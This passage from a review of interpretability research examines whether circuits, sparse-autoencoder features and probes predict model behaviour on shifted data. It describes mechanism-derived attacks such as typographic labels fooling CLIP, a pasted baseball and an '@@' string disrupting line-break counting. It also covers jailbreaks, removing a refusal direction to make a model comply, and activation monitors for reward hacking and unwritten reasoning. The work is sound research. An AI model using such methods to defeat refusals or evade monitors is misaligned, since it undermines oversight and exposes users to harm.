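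For new classes, Chou and colleagues found the opposite. They trained networks to between 88% and 95% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, then froze them and trained a new linear classifier on top to recognise classes from other collections. Networks with a lower effective dimension and utility did worse on the new classes, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted performance only weakly and inconsistently. A likely reason, which Chou and colleagues present as a hypothesis, is that a network which keeps only what separates its ten training classes has discarded details needed to recognise others. An untrained network also has a high dimension, so the comparison makes sense only between models that have learned the original task about equally well.

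Chou and colleagues then tried the markers on 20 architectures from PyTorch, a software library that distributes two sets of trained weights for each. The second set is always more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted that a set that scored higher on both markers would do better on nine other image collections. One set did score higher on both for the 14 architectures listed in the results, and the prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

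Always choosing the first set of weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, only seven fewer than the markers. The markers favoured the first set for 13 of the 14 architectures, and their seven extra successes all come from the other one, WideResNet, for which they correctly favoured the second set. On two large vision transformers, they were right in only one of nine and four of nine comparisons. The comparisons are also not independent, because each architecture contributes nine of them. The experiment shows that ImageNet accuracy is a poor way to choose between these weights, but the gap between 73% and 37% overstates the support for the markers.

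The geometric and circuit approaches were tested on different shifts, so Chou and colleagues' results don't show that geometry predicts better than circuits. The geometric markers worked when the classes were new, but source accuracy was the best predictor when the classes stayed the same and the images were corrupted. PACS keeps the same classes and changes the style of the images, so it is closer to the corruption case, where the markers did not help.

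### Does an unread circuit explain anything?

The Circuit Alignment Score uses some of the same evidence as a mechanistic explanation, since ablation shows which neurons affect the answer "dog". But a computer calculates the score by comparing the graphs, so nobody has to find out whether those neurons respond to ears, fur or grass.

The forecast can be right or wrong depending on what the neurons respond to. Suppose a model recognises horses by the grass around them, and its training photographs, paintings and cartoons all show horses on grass. Its horse circuit could be nearly identical across the three styles, so the model would get a high alignment score but fail to recognise a horse on a beach. Someone could predict this failure from knowing that the circuit detects grass, but not from the score.

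It is also unclear how much the circuits contribute to the score's success. CKA, a standard measure of similarity between activations, had a rank correlation of only 0.58 on PACS. But the alignment score also takes the difference between same-class and cross-class similarity, which CKA does not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using circuits. A fairer test would apply the same subtraction to ordinary activations. This is worth testing because general attention statistics did about as well as interpreted heads on the parenthesis models.

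A developer choosing a model may not care whether a score counts as understanding, as long as it ranks the candidates correctly, but still needs to know when to trust it. Chou and colleagues discovered that their markers fail on corrupted images by testing them on such images, and the failures of a circuit score that nobody has interpreted would also have to be found by testing.

The alignment score's table of similarities could support a more specific prediction. A high similarity between the dog and horse circuits suggests that the model will confuse those animals in pictures of a new style, and Banerjee and colleagues point out such a pair in one of their models. But the 0.88 figure concerns only the ranking of whole models. To show understanding, a researcher would have to work out what the two circuits share, predict which pictures should cause the confusion, and then test the model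 on them.

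## Failures predicted from a mechanism and then produced

Several teams have used an account of a network's internals to predict that a particular odd input would cause a specific error, then built that input and tested it on the network. The input is usually unlike the training data.

### Objects pasted into photographs

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped what the image classifier InceptionV1 had learned to detect. They ran a million training photographs through it and recorded its activations at one random position in each. They then placed similar activations close together on a map, generated a picture of what the network responds to in each part, and estimated which class each part supports.

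Comparing the maps for two similar classes suggested ways to make the network confuse them. One of the pictures that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like a baseball. The network seemed to use one detector for both a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth, so adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale should push the network's answer towards "great white shark". Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". Noodles pasted beside a frying pan pushed the answer towards "wok" less strongly, which fits the map, where the noodle pictures favoured "wok" only slightly.

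They tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The model's classification changed to the intended class for about two in five photographs, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. As a control, they pasted in random noise to check that the patches did more than cover up part of the animal. Noise doesn't look like any object, so this control can't show how often an arbitrary object would have worked.

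### Written labels that mislead CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) examines CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images to text. Goh, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to one idea in several forms, such as a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. According to OpenAI's summary, another neuron responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a picture should therefore activate this neuron, and CLIP classified a dog as a piggy bank when dollar signs were added to its picture. The news site The Decoder describes a similar error with handwriting, in which CLIP took an apple for an iPod because of a note with "iPod" written on it.

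It is unclear how much of this forecast came from the neurons. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. Anyone who knew that CLIP could read might have thought of a misleading label, but the dollar signs would have been harder to guess without the neuron.

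Newer models still make this mistake, though often less frequently. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word. The control images were the same photographs with the writing covered in the note's colour. One of OpenAI's CLIP models was right on 97.8% of the control images but only 36.6% of those with the writing visible, where guessing would give 50%. Across 99 models that match images to text, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. It fell by only 2.7 points for GPT-4o and by 8.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.

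A weakness in one part of a system doesn't determine how the whole system behaves. The LLaVA models, which answer questions about images, combine a CLIP image encoder with a large language model. The encoder scored 33.9% on its own, but a LLaVA model that used it scored 84.9%. A forecast based on the encoder alone would have greatly overestimated the failure.

Later experiments also support the idea that the word's meaning causes most of the loss in accuracy. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested two open models on 600 images with misleading text. Average accuracy fell from 88.9% without the text to 57.1% with it. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the text raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. *Dyslexify* (2026) identifies attention heads in CLIP that carry information about written text to the model's summary of the image, and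 reports that ablating them improves performance on mislabeled images by up to 22%. The 2021 forecast required knowing only that written words and pictures activate the same neurons.

### Disturbing a character count

The most detailed mechanism behind a forecast of this kind comes from Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. A person can see when a line is full, but a language model receives text as tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words and don't state their length. The model has to work out how long the current line is, how long lines usually are in this document, and whether the next word will fit. It does this in four steps:

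1. *Counting.* Attention heads in the first layer attend to the last newline at the start of a line and gradually shift to recent words. While one of these heads attends to the newline, it signals a count of about 5 to 20 characters. Once it stops, it signals about 40, with a correction for long or short words. Five such heads together account for 93% of the variation in the true count.
2. *Storing the count.* The heads' combined output lies on a curve in a six-dimensional part of activation space. The position along the curve represents the number of characters so far.
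3. *Comparing it with the line width.* Newline tokens carry a similar representation of the length of the line they end. "Boundary heads" attend strongly to an earlier newline when the current count is slightly below that length. Several heads respond at different distances from the limit, and together they indicate how many characters remain.
4. *Choosing.* Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. If the word is too long, they raise the probability of a newline.

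In the main example, lines have a limit of 50 characters and the last line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line, and it gives a newline a probability of 0.79. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's stored character count with the average activations for other counts, the prediction changed as the mechanism implied.

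To find an input that would disrupt the count, Gurnee and colleagues examined what the counting heads do in a wider range of text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to `@@`, a delimiter in git diffs (listings of the changes between two versions of a program). Counting from the delimiter can make sense in a diff but would be a mistake in ordinary prose, so the researchers inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads split their attention between the newline and the `@@`, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

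As a control, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same two positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline moderately but left it as the top prediction. A few lowered the probability much more, and most of those were delimiters or other strings common in code, such as `>>`. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to lower the probability more, which supports the explanation.

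The `@@` also affected the model's answer when it had to say which of two pieces of text was shorter, whatever the order of the options. It chose the other text if that text was shorter than the part after the `@@`, as one would expect if the model measured from the `@@` and ignored what came before.

This successful forecast specifies the input, the heads involved and the resulting error. The evidence for how widely it applies is weaker, because the comparison with 180 strings used a single prompt. The description of the heads on ordinary prose also wasn't enough to produce the forecast. From prose, a researcher would conclude that these heads attend to newlines, and only the git diffs showed that they also attend to something else. The input was new because it combined a familiar string with an unfamiliar setting.

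### Brackets averaged over a list

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero to make the networks easier to understand. In the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 weights was nonzero. For a given accuracy on simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same training loss.

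One task is to close a list with `]` if it is flat or `]]` if it contains another list. The circuit first detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages the detector's signal over all the text so far to estimate the nesting depth. A second head favours `]]` if this estimate exceeds a threshold.

An average can mislead a model that uses it in place of a count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector gives 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for every other token. In a text of 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 1/20 = 0.05 and a nested list with two averages 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. In a text of 40 tokens, the nested list also averages 0.05, so the model should wrongly choose `]`. Extra opening brackets should cause the opposite error. A flat list preceded by two unmatched opening brackets averages 3/30 = 0.10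 in a text of 30 tokens, so the model should choose `]]`.

Gao and colleagues produced both failures. The model closed a flat list with `]]` after they put unmatched brackets in a code comment, and it closed very long nested lists with `]`. The second error tracked the strength of the circuit's depth signal as the text got longer, and it occurred in both the full model and the isolated circuit.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the weakness isn't specific to sparse training. This doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit, since a small model could fail on long lists for other reasons. A tester who knew nothing about the circuit might also have tried long lists and stray brackets, but knowing the circuit lets a tester predict the direction of each error and the quantity that controls it. If the head averages over all the text so far, irrelevant text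 before a short nested list should do the same harm as a longer list. Researchers could test this on both sparse and dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

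### Explaining failures that people already knew about

Researchers more often start from a known failure and look for its cause. They can still predict new failures if the explanation implies that other inputs should fail too. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied why language models asked to repeat one word many times eventually produce unrelated text. They found that the first attention layer marks the first token of a text, and that a few neurons then greatly amplify its activations, so later layers attend to it heavily. After many repetitions of a word, the first layer can no longer distinguish the repeated tokens from a first token and marks them too.

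This explains a failure that others had reported in 2023. But the explanation depends on what the first layer can distinguish, and doesn't require the same token to repeat. Yona and colleagues therefore looked for groups of different tokens that this layer treats alike, and found that sequences drawn from one group disturbed the model in the same way. A filter that blocks only repeated words would miss these sequences.

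A case study of web agents shows how much harder this is when the task is less tidy. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent, based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that uses websites on a person's behalf. The agent has to choose from a list of the actions a page allows, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. When asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search field that was not among the options.

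A probe could predict these invented actions before the agent wrote its first word, with an AUC-ROC of 0.80 on new episodes. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of invented actions and spoiled 7% of valid ones. But when Aghzal and colleagues changed the text format of the action list, the probes became much less accurate and the correction much weaker, so the signal was partly tied to the prompt's format.

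Attempts to find the parts responsible were less successful. The best combination of changes to attention heads and other layers corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Amplifying a single layer's output could make the agent invent actions, but these were meaningless strings, whereas the ones it invented without intervention were plausible elements such as a search box. A researcher who checked only whether an error appeared might have mistaken this for the same failure.

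When Aghzal and colleagues removed the agent's chosen action from the list, the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases. They did this to obtain matching pairs of prompts, not to test a prediction, but the result counts against the simple account suggested by the other studies. If the agent settled on a plan and invented whatever the plan required, it should usually have invented an action. Different steps also relied on different information. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its own history when the list was corrupted. The account Aghzal and colleagues give describes known failures but does not identify a new situation in which the agent should fail.

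### Comparison with blind search

A search program can find failures without any explanation of how the model works. It changes an input repeatedly, keeps the changes that push the model towards a wrong answer, and stops when the model gives one. Some of these programs use the model's gradients, so they need access to its weights, but nobody has to interpret the weights.

For image models, searching for errors by optimisation works better than designing them from an understanding of the mechanism. Carter and colleagues say that computer-optimised patches are far more effective than their patches showing baseballs and noodles. The blog post *Pixels still beat text* makes a similar comparison for CLIP. A sticker with the word "bird" makes the model classify a dog as a bird, but small optimised changes to the pixels then easily change the classification to "frog".

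Optimised pixels may look like noise and teach people little, but search can also find failures that people can understand, like the one the baseball exposes. *One Thing to Fool them All* (2021) describes a program that generates patches with recognisable content and uses them to design attacks in which one natural photograph is pasted into another, much as the baseball was pasted into the whale picture.

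Search also finds failures that the original idea doesn't cover. Misleading-label attacks write the name of the wrong class on the image. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues also tried text that doesn't name the wrong class and graphics such as those used in branding. Some combinations succeeded every time, and the attacks transferred to other models with up to 90% effectiveness. Their text attacks worked better than earlier misleading labels.

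Testing the 180 strings in the line-break study was also a small blind search. It would have revealed `@@` without any knowledge of the counting heads, and it did reveal harmful strings that the researchers had not named beforehand. It took far less work than tracing the mechanism. But someone has to know that line breaks are worth testing and that a short string might disturb them. A long document can be changed in too many ways to try them all, and a mechanism can narrow them down.

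*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes finding the circuit for a task, using search to generate inputs that make the model fail, and then tracing which parts of the circuit those inputs affect. This explains failures that search has already found, and it yields predictions only once someone uses the explanation to derive new inputs.

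Like the simplified copies of the bracket models, a circuit can imply failures that the full model does not have. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. In one such input, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model correctly continues with "Stephen", but the circuit gives "Jacob".

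Papers about constructed failures rarely report predicted failures that did not occur, which makes the published successes hard to interpret. If a team derives twenty unusual inputs from a mechanism and reports only the three that work, readers cannot tell that the success rate was 15%. Carter and colleagues are unusually open about this. They say that many class comparisons suggest no useful patch, that some pictures in their maps have no effect when used as patches, and that they tested only one model.

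A fairer test would fix the list of inputs in advance and report every result. It would also give the same number of attempts to a search program and to a person who knows the training data but not the network's internals. To extend the line-break study in this way, researchers could rank several hundred new strings by how much attention the counting heads give them in other documents, then check whether the top-ranked strings do more damage in ordinary prose than an equal number chosen for being common in code.

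## Whether features and circuits found on one dataset hold on another

A mechanistic explanation can be used to predict a model's behaviour out of distribution only if the parts it describes keep the same roles there. Researchers can check this by repeating the analysis on other data. Analysing only prose, for example, would not reveal what the character-counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do in git diffs.

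### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. They interpreted neurons in the last layer by reading the ten sentences in a collection that activated each neuron most, which is a common way to label neurons.

The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with dates. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took objects out of coats and briefcases. Each collection suggests a clear label for the neuron, but the label doesn't fit the other two.

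Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top sets and in 14% of the random sets. But the neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections, and random directions in activation space showed patterns about as often as neurons did.

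Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, whatever the direction represents.

Some directions keep part of their meaning across datasets. The team tested many pairs of a neuron and a word to see whether the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. It did for 27.0% of pairs in the novels and 22.7% in one of the Wikipedia sets. The trend was the same in both collections for 5.9% of pairs, compared with about 3.1% expected by chance.

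### A dictionary with no good entry for refusal

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the unrelated meanings that a single neuron can have, but researchers have to train each autoencoder on some dataset. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two on the activations of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, using 400 million tokens of web text for one and 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations for the other. All other settings were identical, including the size of each autoencoder's dictionary (32,768 entries).

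Kissane and colleagues compared how well the two dictionaries could describe the model's *refusal direction*. This is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and removing it makes the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. A single entry from the chat dictionary approximated this direction at least as well as 32 entries from the web-text dictionary. The chat dictionary's most important entries for refusal were active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. One of the web-text dictionary's most important entries was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text entry closest to the refusal direction was active on individual words such as "bomb", and they interpret it as a general feature for mentions of harm.

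Standard measures of quality barely reflected this gap. On chat data, the web-text dictionary accounted for 75.4% of the variation in the activations and the chat dictionary for 81.2%. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for training to produce an entry for them. The dictionary's training data mattered more than the version of the model. A chat dictionary built from the activations of the base model, which had no chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than a web-text dictionary built from the chat model.

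The experiment covers one small model, with one autoencoder per dataset. The autoencoder trained on web text did not learn a good refusal feature. Lee and colleagues cite this as a case in which a refusal feature found on chat data failed on web text, but the experiment does not show whether the chat feature would keep its meaning there. The practical risk for a forecaster is that the autoencoder lacks a relevant feature, so someone who examined the model with the web-text autoencoder might expect the model to refuse to summarise a history of wartime bombing.

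*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When two autoencoders with 131,000 features each were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. Some older designs were more consistent. A feature's absence from one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

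### Sparse probes against plain ones

An ordinary probe can use every dimension of a model's activations, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few sparse-autoencoder features has fewer ways to fit them. If those features match the concepts the model uses, the sparse probe should transfer better to new data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025 by training probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. Their 4,046 training examples included *jailbreaks*, which are prompts worded to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks. Both sets also contained prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

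The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, including out of distribution. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features did well on the training data and on new examples of the same kind, but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe out of distribution. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which uses all the active features. These probes did worse out of distribution too, so limiting the probe to 20 features can't be the whole explanation. The autoencoder seems to discard information that helps recognise harmful intent.

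In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe more broadly, in conditions where a good set of concepts should help most: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Averaged over datasets, the sparse probes did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, in every condition. The sparse probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but the researchers found no way of combining them with ordinary methods that consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods alone.

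These conclusions depended heavily on the choice of baseline. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains that the team repeatedly saw promising results for sparse autoencoders that disappeared once they worked hard on a competing method. An earlier post by the same team was more favourable to sparse autoencoders.

Results also vary with the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studies whether autoencoder features in Gemma 2 indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. Ordinary probes did better than the autoencoder features within a domain, and the autoencoder features transferred inconsistently to other domains.

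Defenders of sparse autoencoders can point to weaknesses in these comparisons. Ordinary probes learn from labeled examples of what they should detect, while an autoencoder learns its features without task labels. Gemma may also have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case an autoencoder could be working correctly and still lack a feature for it. Smith and colleagues add that their test slightly favored ordinary probes. The autoencoder features had revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and the team removed these differences before the comparison. Without that correction, the ordinary probes might have relied on the formatting.

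This suggests the features could help find problems that nobody has thought to look for, although Kantamneni and colleagues found bad data about as well with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for exploring puzzling failures and see promise in newer designs, but their team reduced its research on improving sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's wider move from reverse-engineering networks to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic continues to work on the method, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and presents a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

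### Circuits for one version of a task

A feature may keep its meaning while the model combines it with other features differently. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also explains another version. They used GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on tasks that each model did reasonably well.

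Rai and colleagues studied four tasks. In indirect object identification, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In entity binding, the prompt describes which object is in which box, and the model outputs the contents of one box. The other two tasks were addition and continuing a repeated sequence. The researchers wrote 32 versions that kept the task the same but changed its wording, complexity or subject matter, and for each version they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections.

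They measured faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is how much more strongly the network favours the correct answer than a specified wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with the circuit's parts ablated too. If m is 6 for the full model, −4 with everything ablated and 5 for the circuit, then f = 9/10 = 0.9.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit found on one version was less faithful on the other than that other version's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

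| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded. Some failures may be minor, since any shortfall larger than the noise counts as a failure, but others are severe. In Qwen, the circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The best results came from repeated sequences, the task associated with induction circuits, but Rai and colleagues tried only three versions of it.

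The overlap between two circuits' connections is a poor predictor of whether the circuits will transfer. The median overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

A circuit can also have high faithfulness while combining several mechanisms. Llama's addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and its entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. When Rai and colleagues mixed the two tasks in one dataset, the standard method returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The same could happen within what researchers consider a single task. The average score would be high, but there would be no single mechanism to trace on new inputs. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples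 by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group.

The size of the parts in a circuit also matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five language models. They built each example's circuit from the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They then built each task's circuit from the parts that appeared in the circuits of at least half of its examples.

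When circuits were made of whole attention heads and layers of neurons, a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. But these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. When circuits were made of single neurons, they were much more specific, but a median of only 3.9% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. A forecaster can therefore expect the same heads and layers to matter on a new input, but learns little about what they will do. Most of the individual neurons that matter will be outside the task's circuit.

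These figures come from one method of estimating effects. A second method gave a specificity gap of 5.4 points for large components, still far smaller than the gap for neurons. The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

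### A circuit that outlives its explanation

The best-studied circuit of this kind is the one GPT-2 small uses for the name task. Researchers had described its algorithm as finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested prompts in which both names appear twice, so the algorithm would discard both and have no name to output.

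The circuit still worked on these prompts. The model reused all of the circuit's components and added only some connections from the input, but the published algorithm no longer described what those components do. Someone who relied on that algorithm would have predicted failure, even though running the circuit on the new prompts would have led them to predict success.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

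*Certified Circuits* addresses a circuit's dependence on the examples used to find it. The method takes a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, deletes each one with probability p, and runs an ordinary circuit-finding algorithm on the rest. It repeats this 1,000 times and keeps only the components that the algorithm selects in more than a fraction τ of the runs.

The resulting circuit provably stays the same after any r changes to the original set, where

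r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and each change adds, removes or replaces one example. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. For images the default settings are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single photograph. Keeping τ at 0.95 and raising p to 0.99 gives r = 59, but each run then sees only about one in a hundred examples.

This guarantee applies to the circuit-finding procedure, not to whether the circuit is faithful to the network or whether the network will use it on other inputs. A shift from photographs to cartoons would replace every example and so exceed all of these limits.

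The paper therefore also tests the circuits on shifted images. For each class, it takes the circuit found on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ablates the rest of the ResNet-101 classifier, and measures how often the circuit correctly labels pictures of that class.

| Image set | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, in distribution | 78% | 83% | 95% |
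| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| OOD-CV, objects in unusual conditions | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-O, anomalous images | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuits were also smaller than the ordinary ones. Some of the neurons the method removed from the circuit for digital watches responded to hands and wrists, while those it kept responded to watch faces. Removing the parts of a circuit that depend on which photographs were used may well remove accidental associations.

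These circuits, however, predict the network's behaviour very poorly. On ImageNet-A, their accuracy is 94% and the network's is 7%. The paper treats the circuits' higher accuracy as a success, which makes sense if the aim is to isolate the concept of a crocodile. But a circuit used to predict what the network will do should make the same mistakes as the network.

The accuracy figures are also weak evidence that a circuit has isolated its concept. The crocodile circuit is scored only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%. Each method's figure is its best result over a range of circuit sizes, and a forecaster could not know which size to choose without seeing the results on the shifted data.

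The same mismatch was milder in the language results. On shifted prompts from a harder version of the name task, GPT-2 small was right 79% of the time, the ordinary circuit 85% and the certified circuit 91%. The certified circuit was more stable, but its accuracy was further from the model's.

### Probes that transfer and probes that don't

Researchers claim less about a model when they train a probe than when they describe a circuit, and some probes transfer well. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise when a language model's answer could lead to serious harm. On real conversations from other sources, the probes had a mean AUC-ROC above 0.91. They did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the conversations, with roughly a millionth of the computing power. The ordinary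 probes in Smith and colleagues' experiment also kept working on new jailbreaks and datasets.

Other probes lost much of their accuracy when the inputs changed. These included the probe for Llama's wrong answers, when tested on prices with a new currency symbol; the probe for robot failures, when tested on shaky images; and the probes for a web agent's invented actions, when tested on action lists in a different format.

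One difference is that some probes detect properties of the text, such as harmful intent or high stakes, which a model plausibly represents similarly across many conversations. Whether the model is about to make a mistake depends instead on its own computation. New kinds of input can cause new kinds of mistakes, which are missing from the probe's training data.

The training data also differ. Smith and colleagues used several jailbreaks and included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, so a probe that reacted only to alarming words would have failed during training. The less successful probes were trained on one prompt format or one set of robot tasks. Location also matters, since probes in Llama usually transferred better when placed where the model computes something it needs for the answer. These experiments differ in too many other ways to show which factor is most important.

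A probe that transfers to new data may still not predict what the model will do. Smith and colleagues label a request harmful whether or not a jailbreak succeeds, so their probe can classify the request correctly without indicating whether the model will comply. AUC-ROC also measures only how well a probe ranks cases, so it can remain perfect even if every score rises on new data and a fixed alarm threshold flags far too many conversations.

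Developers are nevertheless building monitors from activations. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probes need little enough compute to run while a model is working.

Anthropic, which has worked extensively on circuits and sparse autoencoders, has changed its priorities in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that its interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 18 months.

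Tools that translate activations into ordinary text have been more tractable, and Anthropic runs monitors based on them in production. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one such tool and gives a reason for it: the output of sparse autoencoders is still hard to read. According to Lindsey, the monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. But the need for them is growing because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring the written text catches less.

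## Edits to language models guided by interpretability

Unlike a monitor, which only reads activations, an edit changes the model, so making one requires a prediction about behaviour. If a component does the job researchers attribute to it, changing it should alter behaviour in the predicted way, including on inputs they did not use to find it. An account that fits only the inputs used to develop it should produce edits that work only on those inputs.

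### Locating a fact and overwriting it

Language models complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores such facts. Their method, *causal tracing*, compares three runs:

1. *Clean run.* Give the model the prompt and record every activation.
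2. *Corrupted run.* Add random noise to the numbers that encode "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. *Restored run.* Repeat the corrupted run, but put back one clean activation at a chosen layer and position.

The activation's effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If the probability is 0.01 with the noise and 0.41 after restoring one activation, the effect is 0.40.

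Averaged across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the MLP layers, the layers of neurons between the attention layers. Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLP layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

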